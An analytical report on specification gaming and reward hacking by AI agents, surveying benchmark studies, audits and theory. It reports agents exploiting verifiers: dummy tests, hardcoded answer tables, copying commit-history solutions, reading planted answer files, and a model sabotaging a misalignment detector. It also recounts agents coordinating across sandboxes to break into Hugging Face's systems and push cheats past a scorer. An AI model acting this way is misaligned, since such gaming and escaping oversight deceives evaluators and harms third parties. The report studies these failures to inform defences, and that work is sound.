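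Something similar happened in NetHack, a game where the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. As with the Lego stack, success is too rare to serve as the only reward, so designers commonly use the game's score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters instead of going deeper.

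### A robot that slid instead of walking

Sometimes the reward would be adequate if the environment behaved as the designer expected. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designer had assumed that a legged robot would have to walk to get anywhere in the simulator, as it would in real life.

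Dharna and colleagues separate these errors from faulty rewards because the repairs usually differ. A faulty reward needs a new definition of success, while a faulty environment needs a bug fix or an explicit constraint. They admit the boundary is fuzzy. In Coast Runners, for instance, the designers could have changed the score or stopped the targets from reappearing.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs matter outside simulators because the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction, meaning that the designer's simplified picture of the environment left out something the agent could use. Designers of real systems also rely on simplified pictures, so those systems have the same problem.

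### The Patriot missile system

A simplified picture can also be accurate when the designer adopts it and become wrong later. The Patriot, an American missile defence system, is an example, although it ran conventional software, not a learning agent. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for the US Congress, found that its designers had expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound), and to stay at one site for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army generally kept Patriot batteries in fixed positions and used them against Scud missiles, which fly at about Mach 5.

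After the Patriot's radar detected a missile, its computer predicted where the missile would appear next and ignored everything outside that area, known as the range gate. The prediction depended on the computer's clock, which counted tenths of a second from when the system started. The computer lost a little precision when it converted this count for the calculation, and the error grew in proportion to how long the system had been running.

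| Hours of continuous operation | Error in the calculated time (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running time, a Scud would be outside the range gate. The gate's shift was proportional to running time multiplied by the target's speed, so it was about 60 times as large after 100 hours against a Mach 5 missile as after four hours against a Mach 2 aircraft.

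On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift of the range gate after eight hours. Officials assumed other users did not run their systems for that long. They corrected the software anyway, but did not work out how long a Patriot could run before it became ineffective. A message to users warned of "very long run times" without giving a number, because officials presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

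*Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the software depended on an assumption that operators would restart it frequently, or that incoming missiles would be slower. Tests under the original conditions might not have revealed the problem, because the error was small after a few hours. Similarly, programs with the Year 2000 bug stored years as two digits and worked as long as every year they had to handle began with 19.

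### A hand in front of the camera

People can often recognise a good result more easily than they can define one, so some designers let a person judge. In a 2017 experiment, researchers tried to train an agent to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. They showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which came closer to the goal, and trained the agent on the answers. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

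The people judging the clips knew what grasping was, so a more precise definition would not have helped them. They lacked information because they saw the scene from only one angle. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate, according to the account that Dharna and colleagues quote.

An automated judge can miss things too. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, a system that researchers trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs. A plain map lacks the detail needed to recover the photograph, so the system learned to hide that detail in the map as a faint pattern. People could not see the pattern, and the program meant to distinguish generated maps from real ones also missed it, at least at first.

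### Answers within the agent's reach

Designers commonly assume that an agent cannot affect its specification. Krakovna and colleagues accept this assumption for an agent in a sealed-off simulation, but not for one acting in the real world, where the reward is stored on a computer or in somebody's head. An agent that can reach the reward may be able to change it, which they call reward tampering, and an agent that can reach the answers may copy them.

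SWE-Bench Pro had this problem in addition to its faulty tests. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. Better tests of the code would not have caught this, because the copied code was correct. It would satisfy someone who only wanted the feature, but a benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can write the code itself.

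A far more serious failure occurred in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the research organisation METR, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days, despite working in what Greenblatt describes as separate sandboxes. Part of their effort went into getting the evaluation's scorer to accept cheats. The specification had depended on barriers between the agents and around them that did not hold.

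## Does the evidence show that the risk rises with complexity?

The evidence does not directly show that the risk rises with complexity. A direct test would ask comparable designers to specify tasks that differ in their number of conditions, but not in length or difficulty, and then count the mistakes. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Researchers have instead measured how agents behave on larger or harder tasks, and how many faults auditors find in existing tasks. Many of these results fit the claim, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

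### Larger programs with the same number of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether the risk rises with complexity. It gives coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a reference solution. The smallest task, a parser for the JSON data format, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, an operating system kernel, takes about 110,000.

For each task, the agent received a written description and a set of visible tests, which it could run while it worked. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The description requires such combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both sets,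 as the reference solution does.

Zhao and colleagues define the gap, Δ, as the difference between two pass rates:

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

One agent's database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, for a gap of 65 percentage points.

Over about 2,000 runs, the agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, the gap grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, or about 50 points between 1,500 and 110,000 lines. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

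Zhao and colleagues explain this with a version of the counting argument. In their benchmark, the number of visible tests hardly grew with program size, averaging 53 for programs under 10,000 lines and 54 for those above 25,000, although the longer programs were about nine times as long. The agents therefore had about ten visible tests per thousand lines on the shorter programs and about one on the longer ones.

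SpecBench is thus a reasonable model of designers who write the same number of tests however large the job is, but it is less informative about those who write more tests for bigger jobs.

### Other reasons for the gap to grow

SpecBench leaves feature combinations out of the visible tests by design in every task, so the gap measures how much harm this kind of omission does, not how often designers make it. The assumption under test is that a program whose features all work separately will also work as a whole. SpecBench provides evidence that this assumption fails more badly in larger programs, but not that the number of mistaken assumptions rises.

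Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", but they found that deliberate exploits were rare when they inspected the programs. More often, the agent had written each feature separately, and the pieces of code did not share the information they needed to work together. In the database program with the 65-point gap, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. The broken database still passed the visible tests, so this was a false acceptance, but not a deliberate exploit.

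An honest agent's failures depend on how hard the job is as well as on how good the tests are. In one experiment that helps separate the two, the researchers added tests of feature combinations to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so missing tests had probably caused most of it. On a task to write a C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. If missing tests were the whole problem, adding them should have narrowed the gap on every task.

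The larger tasks differed from the smaller ones in programming language as well as size. Seven of the nine tasks under 10,000 lines were in Python, whereas all those of 25,000 lines or more were in C or Go. The researchers limited each step of an agent's work to 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, so agents generally got no more time per step for a bigger program. Some results also rest on very few tests. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth nine points.

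Lines of code measure a task's length more directly than its complexity, and they account for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues note that some small tasks involve awkward interactions, while some large ones divide easily into modules. A better measure would count the interactions that the description requires.

Zhao and colleagues also ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Strong and weak models did about equally well on the visible tests and differed only on the held-out ones. Every model worked from the same specifications, so this difference must come from the models themselves. The experiments used models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which its developer has since replaced, so the gaps may well be smaller now even though nobody has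 improved the tests.

Most of the gap in this result comes from honest mistakes, which a better programmer makes less often. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that a more capable agent is better at finding loopholes, and it provides little evidence about whether stronger models would cheat less.

All four authors work at Weco AI, and three of them helped write AIDE, one of the search methods compared in the experiments, but the results don't make it look good. On the C compiler task, the agent Codex worked out the correct outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose it over a real compiler from earlier in the same run, which had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, because the table had the higher visible score.

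### A compiler that accepted invalid programs

Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler had passed every test in a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, but its developers' tests had a gap, one that was not created for SpecBench.

In SpecBench, a C compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests. It handled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs, which a C compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The developers' suite checked that valid programs ran correctly, but not that the compiler rejected invalid ones.

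Tests of every combination of valid features would still have missed this condition, because they would include no invalid programs. The case also counts against program size as the main explanation. Agents that worked on the same task without supervision had a median gap of 55 points, almost four times as large, although the reference solution for that task is only about 50,000 lines long. The comparison is rough because the two sets of compilers came from very different development processes, but better tests and human supervision may matter more than size.

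### Harder games with the same loopholes

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) kept the mistakes in the specification fixed and varied the difficulty of the task. It used three puzzles: Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word; the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one; and the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order.

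The researchers planted two loopholes in each puzzle. One was a file containing the answer, and the other was a bug in the game's code, which the model could read. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug let the player put a larger disk on a smaller one. Because the researchers knew exactly where the loopholes were, their software could record every use without a person or another model having to judge whether the agent had cheated.

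Each puzzle had five levels of difficulty. As difficulty increased, the number of guesses allowed in Wordle fell from six to two, the number of disks rose from three to seven, and the number of random moves that scrambled the tiles rose from 5 to 50. Five models played ten games at each level of each puzzle. For most models and puzzles, the share of games in which the model used a loophole rose steadily with difficulty.

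Harder levels increased the benefit of cheating. A player with six guesses has a good chance of finding the word honestly, while a player with two will usually fail without the answer file. The number of specification errors did not rise, because every level of a puzzle had the same two loopholes. Nor did the tasks become more complex in this report's sense, since a seven-disk tower takes more moves than a three-disk one but follows the same rules.

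Reports of specification gaming could therefore become more common as tasks get harder, even if designers made no more mistakes.

A more complicated environment can also lower the risk. In a further Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues made the answer file harder to reach by placing it deeper among other files and, at the last difficulty level, encrypting it. The models used the file less often as it became harder to reach. Two of the five used it in every run when the instructions gave its location, but never when they had to look for it. A large system may contain more loopholes than a small one, but each may be harder to find.

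The experiment ran only ten games per setting, so one game changes a model's rate by ten percentage points. The instructions gave the rules of the game but did not forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. But the models' written reasoning suggests that many cases were deliberate. In a Wordle game with only two guesses, the program filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word, and one model wrote that it would exploit this.

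More realistic tasks give similar results. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave each command-line task in Terminal-Bench a folder containing the reference solution, the tests and a note explaining what they were for. They classed a task as easy if models took up to 5 minutes on average to solve it legitimately, medium if they took up to 15, and hard if they took longer or never solved it.

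The difficulty comparison used runs in which the instructions warned of a possible vulnerability and told the agent to avoid it. Agents still opened the planted files in 113 runs, and tended to do so more often on harder tasks. But one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 52 of those runs, so the average may largely reflect its behaviour. As in the games, the researchers had planted the same kinds of loophole in every task, so the comparison measures how often agents used loopholes, not whether harder tasks contain more of them.

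### Long tasks in which no known exploit succeeded

Very long tasks give agents more time to look for loopholes. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks that they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers, in another programming language. They tried 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, or 1,300 runs in all, and used a language model to examine the full record of each run for signs of cheating.

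In 13.8% of the runs, the agent appeared to try to exploit the environment or the verifier. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, it submitted work that contained a clear bypass of the verifier. None of those submissions earned the reward.

The Kubernetes task required a submission to pass at least 3,000 tests with no failures. In one attempt, the agent wrote a script that emptied the existing tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. Separate checks on the tests and tools caught this and set the reward to zero.

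Desai and colleagues give several reasons to expect cheating to be a bigger problem on long tasks. Agents have hours to inspect files and try shortcuts. Verifiers with many parts also have more places to attack, such as build scripts, stored answers and tools that an agent can replace. Cheating also often takes less computation than honest work. Attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, as honest attempts at the same task.

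The complexity claim plausibly applies to verifiers with many parts too. But SWE-Marathon contains no short tasks for comparison, so it cannot show that longer tasks have more loopholes. The rate of submitted exploits also depended heavily on the model. On the same 20 tasks, it was 26% for GPT-5.5, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and zero for MiniMax M2.7.

No exploit earned a reward, which suggests that careful designers can protect even a very large task against the methods that current agents try. This protection took considerable work, as the team used agents to look for loopholes before release and fixed 12 that they found. Engineers who knew the relevant systems had written the tasks, so 12 loopholes across a project of this size suggests that such mistakes are common. Again, there is no comparable figure for small tasks written by the same people.

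The zero may also be an undercount. If an agent cheated without leaving a trace in the record, and the verifier did not notice, the run would count as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their cheating rates as lower bounds.

### What auditors found in coding tasks

Audits are better suited to counting designers' mistakes, because auditors look for faults in the specification, whether or not an agent has exploited them. OpenAI has audited two coding benchmarks whose tasks differ in length.

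SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 Python tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 to replace an earlier, faultier set. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three checking each one independently, and OpenAI kept those that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the reviewers missed many faults.

The new audit covered 138 tasks that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

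In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the instructions did not mention. One task asked for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the instructions did not include. For example, a programmer had fixed three problems in the mathematics library SymPy with one change. The task described only one of the problems, but its tests checked all three.

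The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the full set. The true share is probably higher, because this audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The audit was also likely to miss lenient tests, because it chose tasks that a model often failed, and a lenient test lets the model pass. Memorisation can also hide tests that are too strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that the model had seen some of the solutions or related material in training.

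OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Its tasks are longer, with a median of 583 steps compared with 187 for the original SWE-bench, according to Desai and colleagues. The 30% is an estimate for the whole benchmark, while the 16% for SWE-bench Verified is a minimum based only on tasks that one model often failed, so the two figures don't show that the error rate nearly doubles when tasks get longer. Experts had also tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified before its release, which should have lowered its rate.

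SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified differ in more than task length. SWE-Bench Pro covers Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's note *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a user who had audited the whole benchmark judged 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable. That range excludes tasks whose only fault is a lenient test, which OpenAI did count. But its low end is below the 16% minimum for SWE-bench Verified, so the longer tasks may not be more error-prone.

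### Errors in very difficult mathematics problems

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, helps separate difficulty from complexity. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve and sometimes several days. But the test of success is simple, because it depends mainly on whether the final answer is right.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

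If difficulty caused the errors, the hardest problems should have had the highest error rate. The website systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, gives separate counts for Tier 4, the hardest problems, and for the three tiers below it.

| FrontierMath problems | Original number | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

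The hardest tier had a slightly lower rate, but it had only 50 problems, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems, compared with less than 2% of the other problems, perhaps because errors in research-level mathematics are harder to fix.

These results do not fit well with a simple version of the complexity claim, because the error rate is at least as high as in the coding benchmarks even though each problem has a single answer to check. One possible explanation is that a problem with a simple test can still depend on many details. The author has to state every condition of the problem correctly and then carry out a long derivation, and one mistake anywhere can make the reference answer wrong. If this explanation is right, counting only the conditions that the agent's answer must meet would underestimate the risk.

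### Requirements errors in spacecraft

Engineers studied faulty specifications long before anyone wrote specifications for AI agents. *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz separated the errors that could have endangered a spacecraft from the rest and looked for their causes.

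The dangerous errors came most often from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. The misunderstandings about connections fit the counting argument. However, Lutz was sorting errors by cause, and both spacecraft were complex, so the study had no simpler system to compare them with.

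## What happens when an agent optimises against a flawed specification?

Even a very rare loophole can dominate an agent's behaviour once training rewards it, so the number of mistakes in a specification is a poor guide to how much harm they will do.

### How a rare loophole becomes common

If one attempt in 10,000 hits a loophole by chance, a designer who watches 100 trial attempts has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a training run of 100,000 attempts will almost certainly hit it.

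The outcome depends on how training changes the agent. In the simplest model, each round of training multiplies the probability of every rewarded behaviour by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 100%. Suppose the factor is two, and at the start 20% of the agent's answers are correct, 1% exploit a loophole, and the verifier rejects the other 79%.

| Rounds of training | Correct | Loophole | Rejected |
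|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 1 | 33% | 1.7% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 5 | 85% | 4.3% | 11% |
| 10 | 95% | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Loophole answers become almost five times as common, but correct answers grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The mix settles at 20 correct answers for every loophole answer, or about 95% and 5%. Training has helped a lot here, but more of it won't remove the remaining 5%.

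The outcome is much worse on a task the agent can hardly do. If 1% of its answers are correct and 20% exploit the loophole at the start, 5% are correct and 95% exploit the loophole at the end. The verifier accepts nearly every answer in both cases.

### When correctness falls while the reward rises

Correctness never falls in that model, but it can in real training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of the problem. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A reward is hackable if there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the expected reward but lowers the expected value of what the designer wants.

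One reliable loophole is enough to make a verifier hackable. An agent that answers correctly half the time and otherwise fails the check earns an average reward of 0.5, while an agent that always uses the loophole earns 1 without ever answering correctly. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the agent may use any randomised policy, and neither the reward nor the true goal scores all policies equally, the reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, which hardly any proxy does.

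This result is about which policies exist, and training may never reach the bad ones. Moya and colleagues work out when it does. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then p(1 − q), if the verifier accepts every correct answer. Writing ṗ and q̇ for the rates at which p and q change, correctness falls whenever

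p q̇ > (1 − q) ṗ

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers are accepted. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 62% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 50% to 53%, the reward goes up but correct answers fall from 30% to about 29% of all answers.

So the question is when q grows. For each group of answers, there is a direction in which a small change to the agent's weights most increases the (log) probability of that group. Call these directions s_G for correct answers, s_H for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and s_N for rejected answers. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows exactly when

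(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are. The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers.

An agent might have only three possible behaviours, each controlled by its own adjustable number, with a standard formula, the softmax, turning the three numbers into probabilities. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so errors grow as a share of accepted answers only if they already make up more than half of them. If a loophole starts at one accepted answer in 21, its share would shrink. But a language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so learning to give one kind of answer also changes how often it gives the others. The first term can then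 be positive, and even a small share of errors can grow.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that ended in the correct two digits but was otherwise wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

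The researchers had made the loophole unusually easy to find and use, so the figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on what share of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose for a while before falling, and at 50% it fell from the start. Early progress is therefore weak evidence that a specification is sound.

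### Why the training record does not reveal the problem

Moya and colleagues prove that a designer cannot detect wrongly accepted answers from a training record that contains only the prompts, the answers, the verifier's decisions and quantities computed from them. If the verifier makes the same decisions in a world where every accepted answer is right and in a world where some are wrong, training proceeds identically in both and leaves the same record, so no program that uses only the record can tell the two worlds apart.

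The proof assumes that nobody has any other information about correctness. In practice, a person can audit some of the answers by reading them. In the digit experiment, the researchers used correct labels for accepted answers to steer each update away from known errors. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The labels took no effort to obtain and were always right, whereas an auditor of a complex task may overlook the same things as the designer.

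### Goals that leave something out

An agent can also do harm without exploiting a loophole, much as paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving. Suppose a coding agent has ten hours to divide between adding features to a program and making it secure. The program's value to its user is the hours spent on features multiplied by the hours spent on security, but the agent is rewarded only for features. An agent that maximises this reward will spend all ten hours on features, leaving the program with a value of zero.

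| Hours on features | Hours on security | Reward | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At first the agent has spare time, so pursuing the reward also helps the user. Once it has used all ten hours, it can add features only by taking time from security, and the value falls to zero while the reward keeps rising. If the value were the sum of the hours spent on each, moving an hour from security to features would not change it.

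*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) assumes that people value every attribute of an outcome, that resources are limited, and that the reward includes only some of the attributes. It proves that, under certain conditions, continuing to optimise any such reward eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. Roughly, the conditions are that the omitted attributes can fall very far and that no achievable gain in the others can make up for the loss.

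Many real tasks don't meet these conditions. Spare resources may be plentiful, an attribute may be unable to fall below a certain level, or the agent may stop early. But the theorem suggests why omissions matter more in complex tasks. Each requirement the designer leaves out is one more that the agent can take time or effort away from.

### False acceptances and false rejections

Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, though Moya and colleagues assume that they never reject a correct answer. The damage depends on whether the agent can predict these mistakes.

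If a verifier errs at random, accepting wrong answers with probability a and rejecting right ones with probability b, then a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, for example, these averages are 0.8 and 0.1. Right answers earn more whenever a + b is less than 1, so training still pushes in the right direction, but more slowly.

A loophole is different because the agent can trigger the false acceptance every time. Errors that affect honest work then make the loophole relatively more rewarding. Suppose the earlier agent, which starts with 20% correct and 1% loophole answers, now faces a verifier that rejects half of the correct answers at random. If each behaviour grows every round by a factor of one plus its average reward, correct answers grow by a factor of 1.5 and loophole answers by a factor of 2. Correct answers peak at about 62% of the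 total after seven rounds. Loophole answers outnumber correct ones by round 11 and make up 94% of the total by round 20. The average reward rises throughout, from 0.11 to 0.97. Rejecting half of the correct answers is extreme, but the worst mathematics checker that Gupta and Joshi cite rejected 46%.

False rejections often follow a pattern too. If a verifier rejects "0.5" but accepts "1/2", the agent can learn to write fractions, which does little harm if the designer doesn't care about the format. If the verifier rejects every correct answer, the agent can't learn the task.

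*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared different verifier faults on a task where the true score could be computed exactly. A language model was given an automatic decision to allow or block an action and had to explain it by citing which of ten features, such as the user's role and the type of tool, had determined it. The researchers trained the same model with an exact verifier and with several faulty ones, measuring the true score throughout. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training.

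| Fault in the verifier | True score after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Gives credit for citing enough features but ignores extra ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses an out-of-date policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |

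When the verifier ignored extra features, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. This verifier scored the trained model at 0.940, although the model's true score had fallen. The verifier that checked only the decision did less damage, because in 137 of the 150 training steps it gave every attempt full marks, which left the model nothing to learn from.

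The out-of-date policy did little harm even though its scores were much too low. This kind of training compares attempts at the same task, so an error that lowers all the scores but mostly preserves their order hardly matters. The 15% noise did more damage than one might expect from its rate because, with ten features, it corrupts the scoring of about 80% of attempts.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers that score too high are more dangerous than those that score too low. For the same amount of misranking, the damage was about 2.3 times as great. The direction of the effect held when they repeated the work with different software and models, but its size did not. Padding lowered the model's true score by about 0.22 points in the original runs but by 0.02 to 0.10 in the repeats, and they could not explain the difference. They also trained no model larger than about four billion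 parameters.

Arunkumar and colleagues cite a contrary result from Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who added random errors to the checking of school mathematics problems and found false rejections more damaging than false acceptances. The two findings are compatible if the worst false acceptances are those an agent can learn to cause. A designer who has to choose should probably accept some random false rejections to close a reliable loophole, but not so many that honest work is no longer rewarded.

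### What else an agent may learn

An agent trained on a flawed specification may also learn to look for loopholes elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model on deliberately vulnerable environments. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting agents attacked third-party systems in simulated evaluations to obtain higher rewards. Because the flaws were deliberate, this result shows that such behaviour can arise, but not that a few ordinary mistakes will cause it.

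The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which reward hacking also had effects beyond the original tasks. When the researchers asked a model that had learned reward hacking to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming work, so a designer who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem.

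Attempts to reward good behaviour can fail in the same way. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back one training run in which agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

### Do more capable agents exploit more?

Krakovna and colleagues expected better learning algorithms to find loopholes that worse ones miss. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provided early evidence from four domains. Phan and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that stronger optimisation could raise the proxy reward while lowering performance on the intended goal.

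Some later tests of language models had similar results. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic created versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more.

The opposing argument is that a more capable agent is also better at working out what the designer meant, and may choose not to exploit a loophole it finds. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores for stronger models, though mostly because those models made fewer honest mistakes. A more direct test has to give agents a chance to cheat and record whether they do.

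CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, does this in most of its ten categories of task. In one, the agent competes in a tournament where it has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. The photograph's metadata points to a file with the supposed answer. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing the pointer doesn't. Overall cheating rates for nine current agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

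Phan and colleagues also compared two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with newer ones on four matched tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and cheated less often when they did find one, which supports the view that capability makes cheating worse. But the size of the difference varied by model family, and its direction varied by task. Averaging the published rates across the four tasks gives about 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 56% for GPT-5 and 61% for GPT-6 Astra. On creative writing, GPT-5 cheated in 95% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 35%, whereas on protein design the rates were 5% and 70%.

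Cheating can also fall sharply from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5 cheated at an average rate of 49% and Claude Opus 5.5 at about 11%, excluding sycophancy, which Phan and colleagues measured differently. New models differ in training as well as capability, so neither comparison isolates the effect of capability.

A model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. Adding "Don't cheat!" cut GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. In a separate chess test, GPT-6 Astra consulted a forbidden chess engine in 90% of games when the instructions described its opponents as "current best-in-class chess algorithms", but in only 15% when that one sentence was changed to say "other players". The original wording set a goal that no model could reach by its own play, which may have encouraged cheating and also made the rules less clear.

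An agent can understand the intention behind a specification and still not respect it. During a protein design test, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission because using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file in its next action. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, considers current models extremely good at following explicit instructions but expects that smarter ones might find new ways around them.

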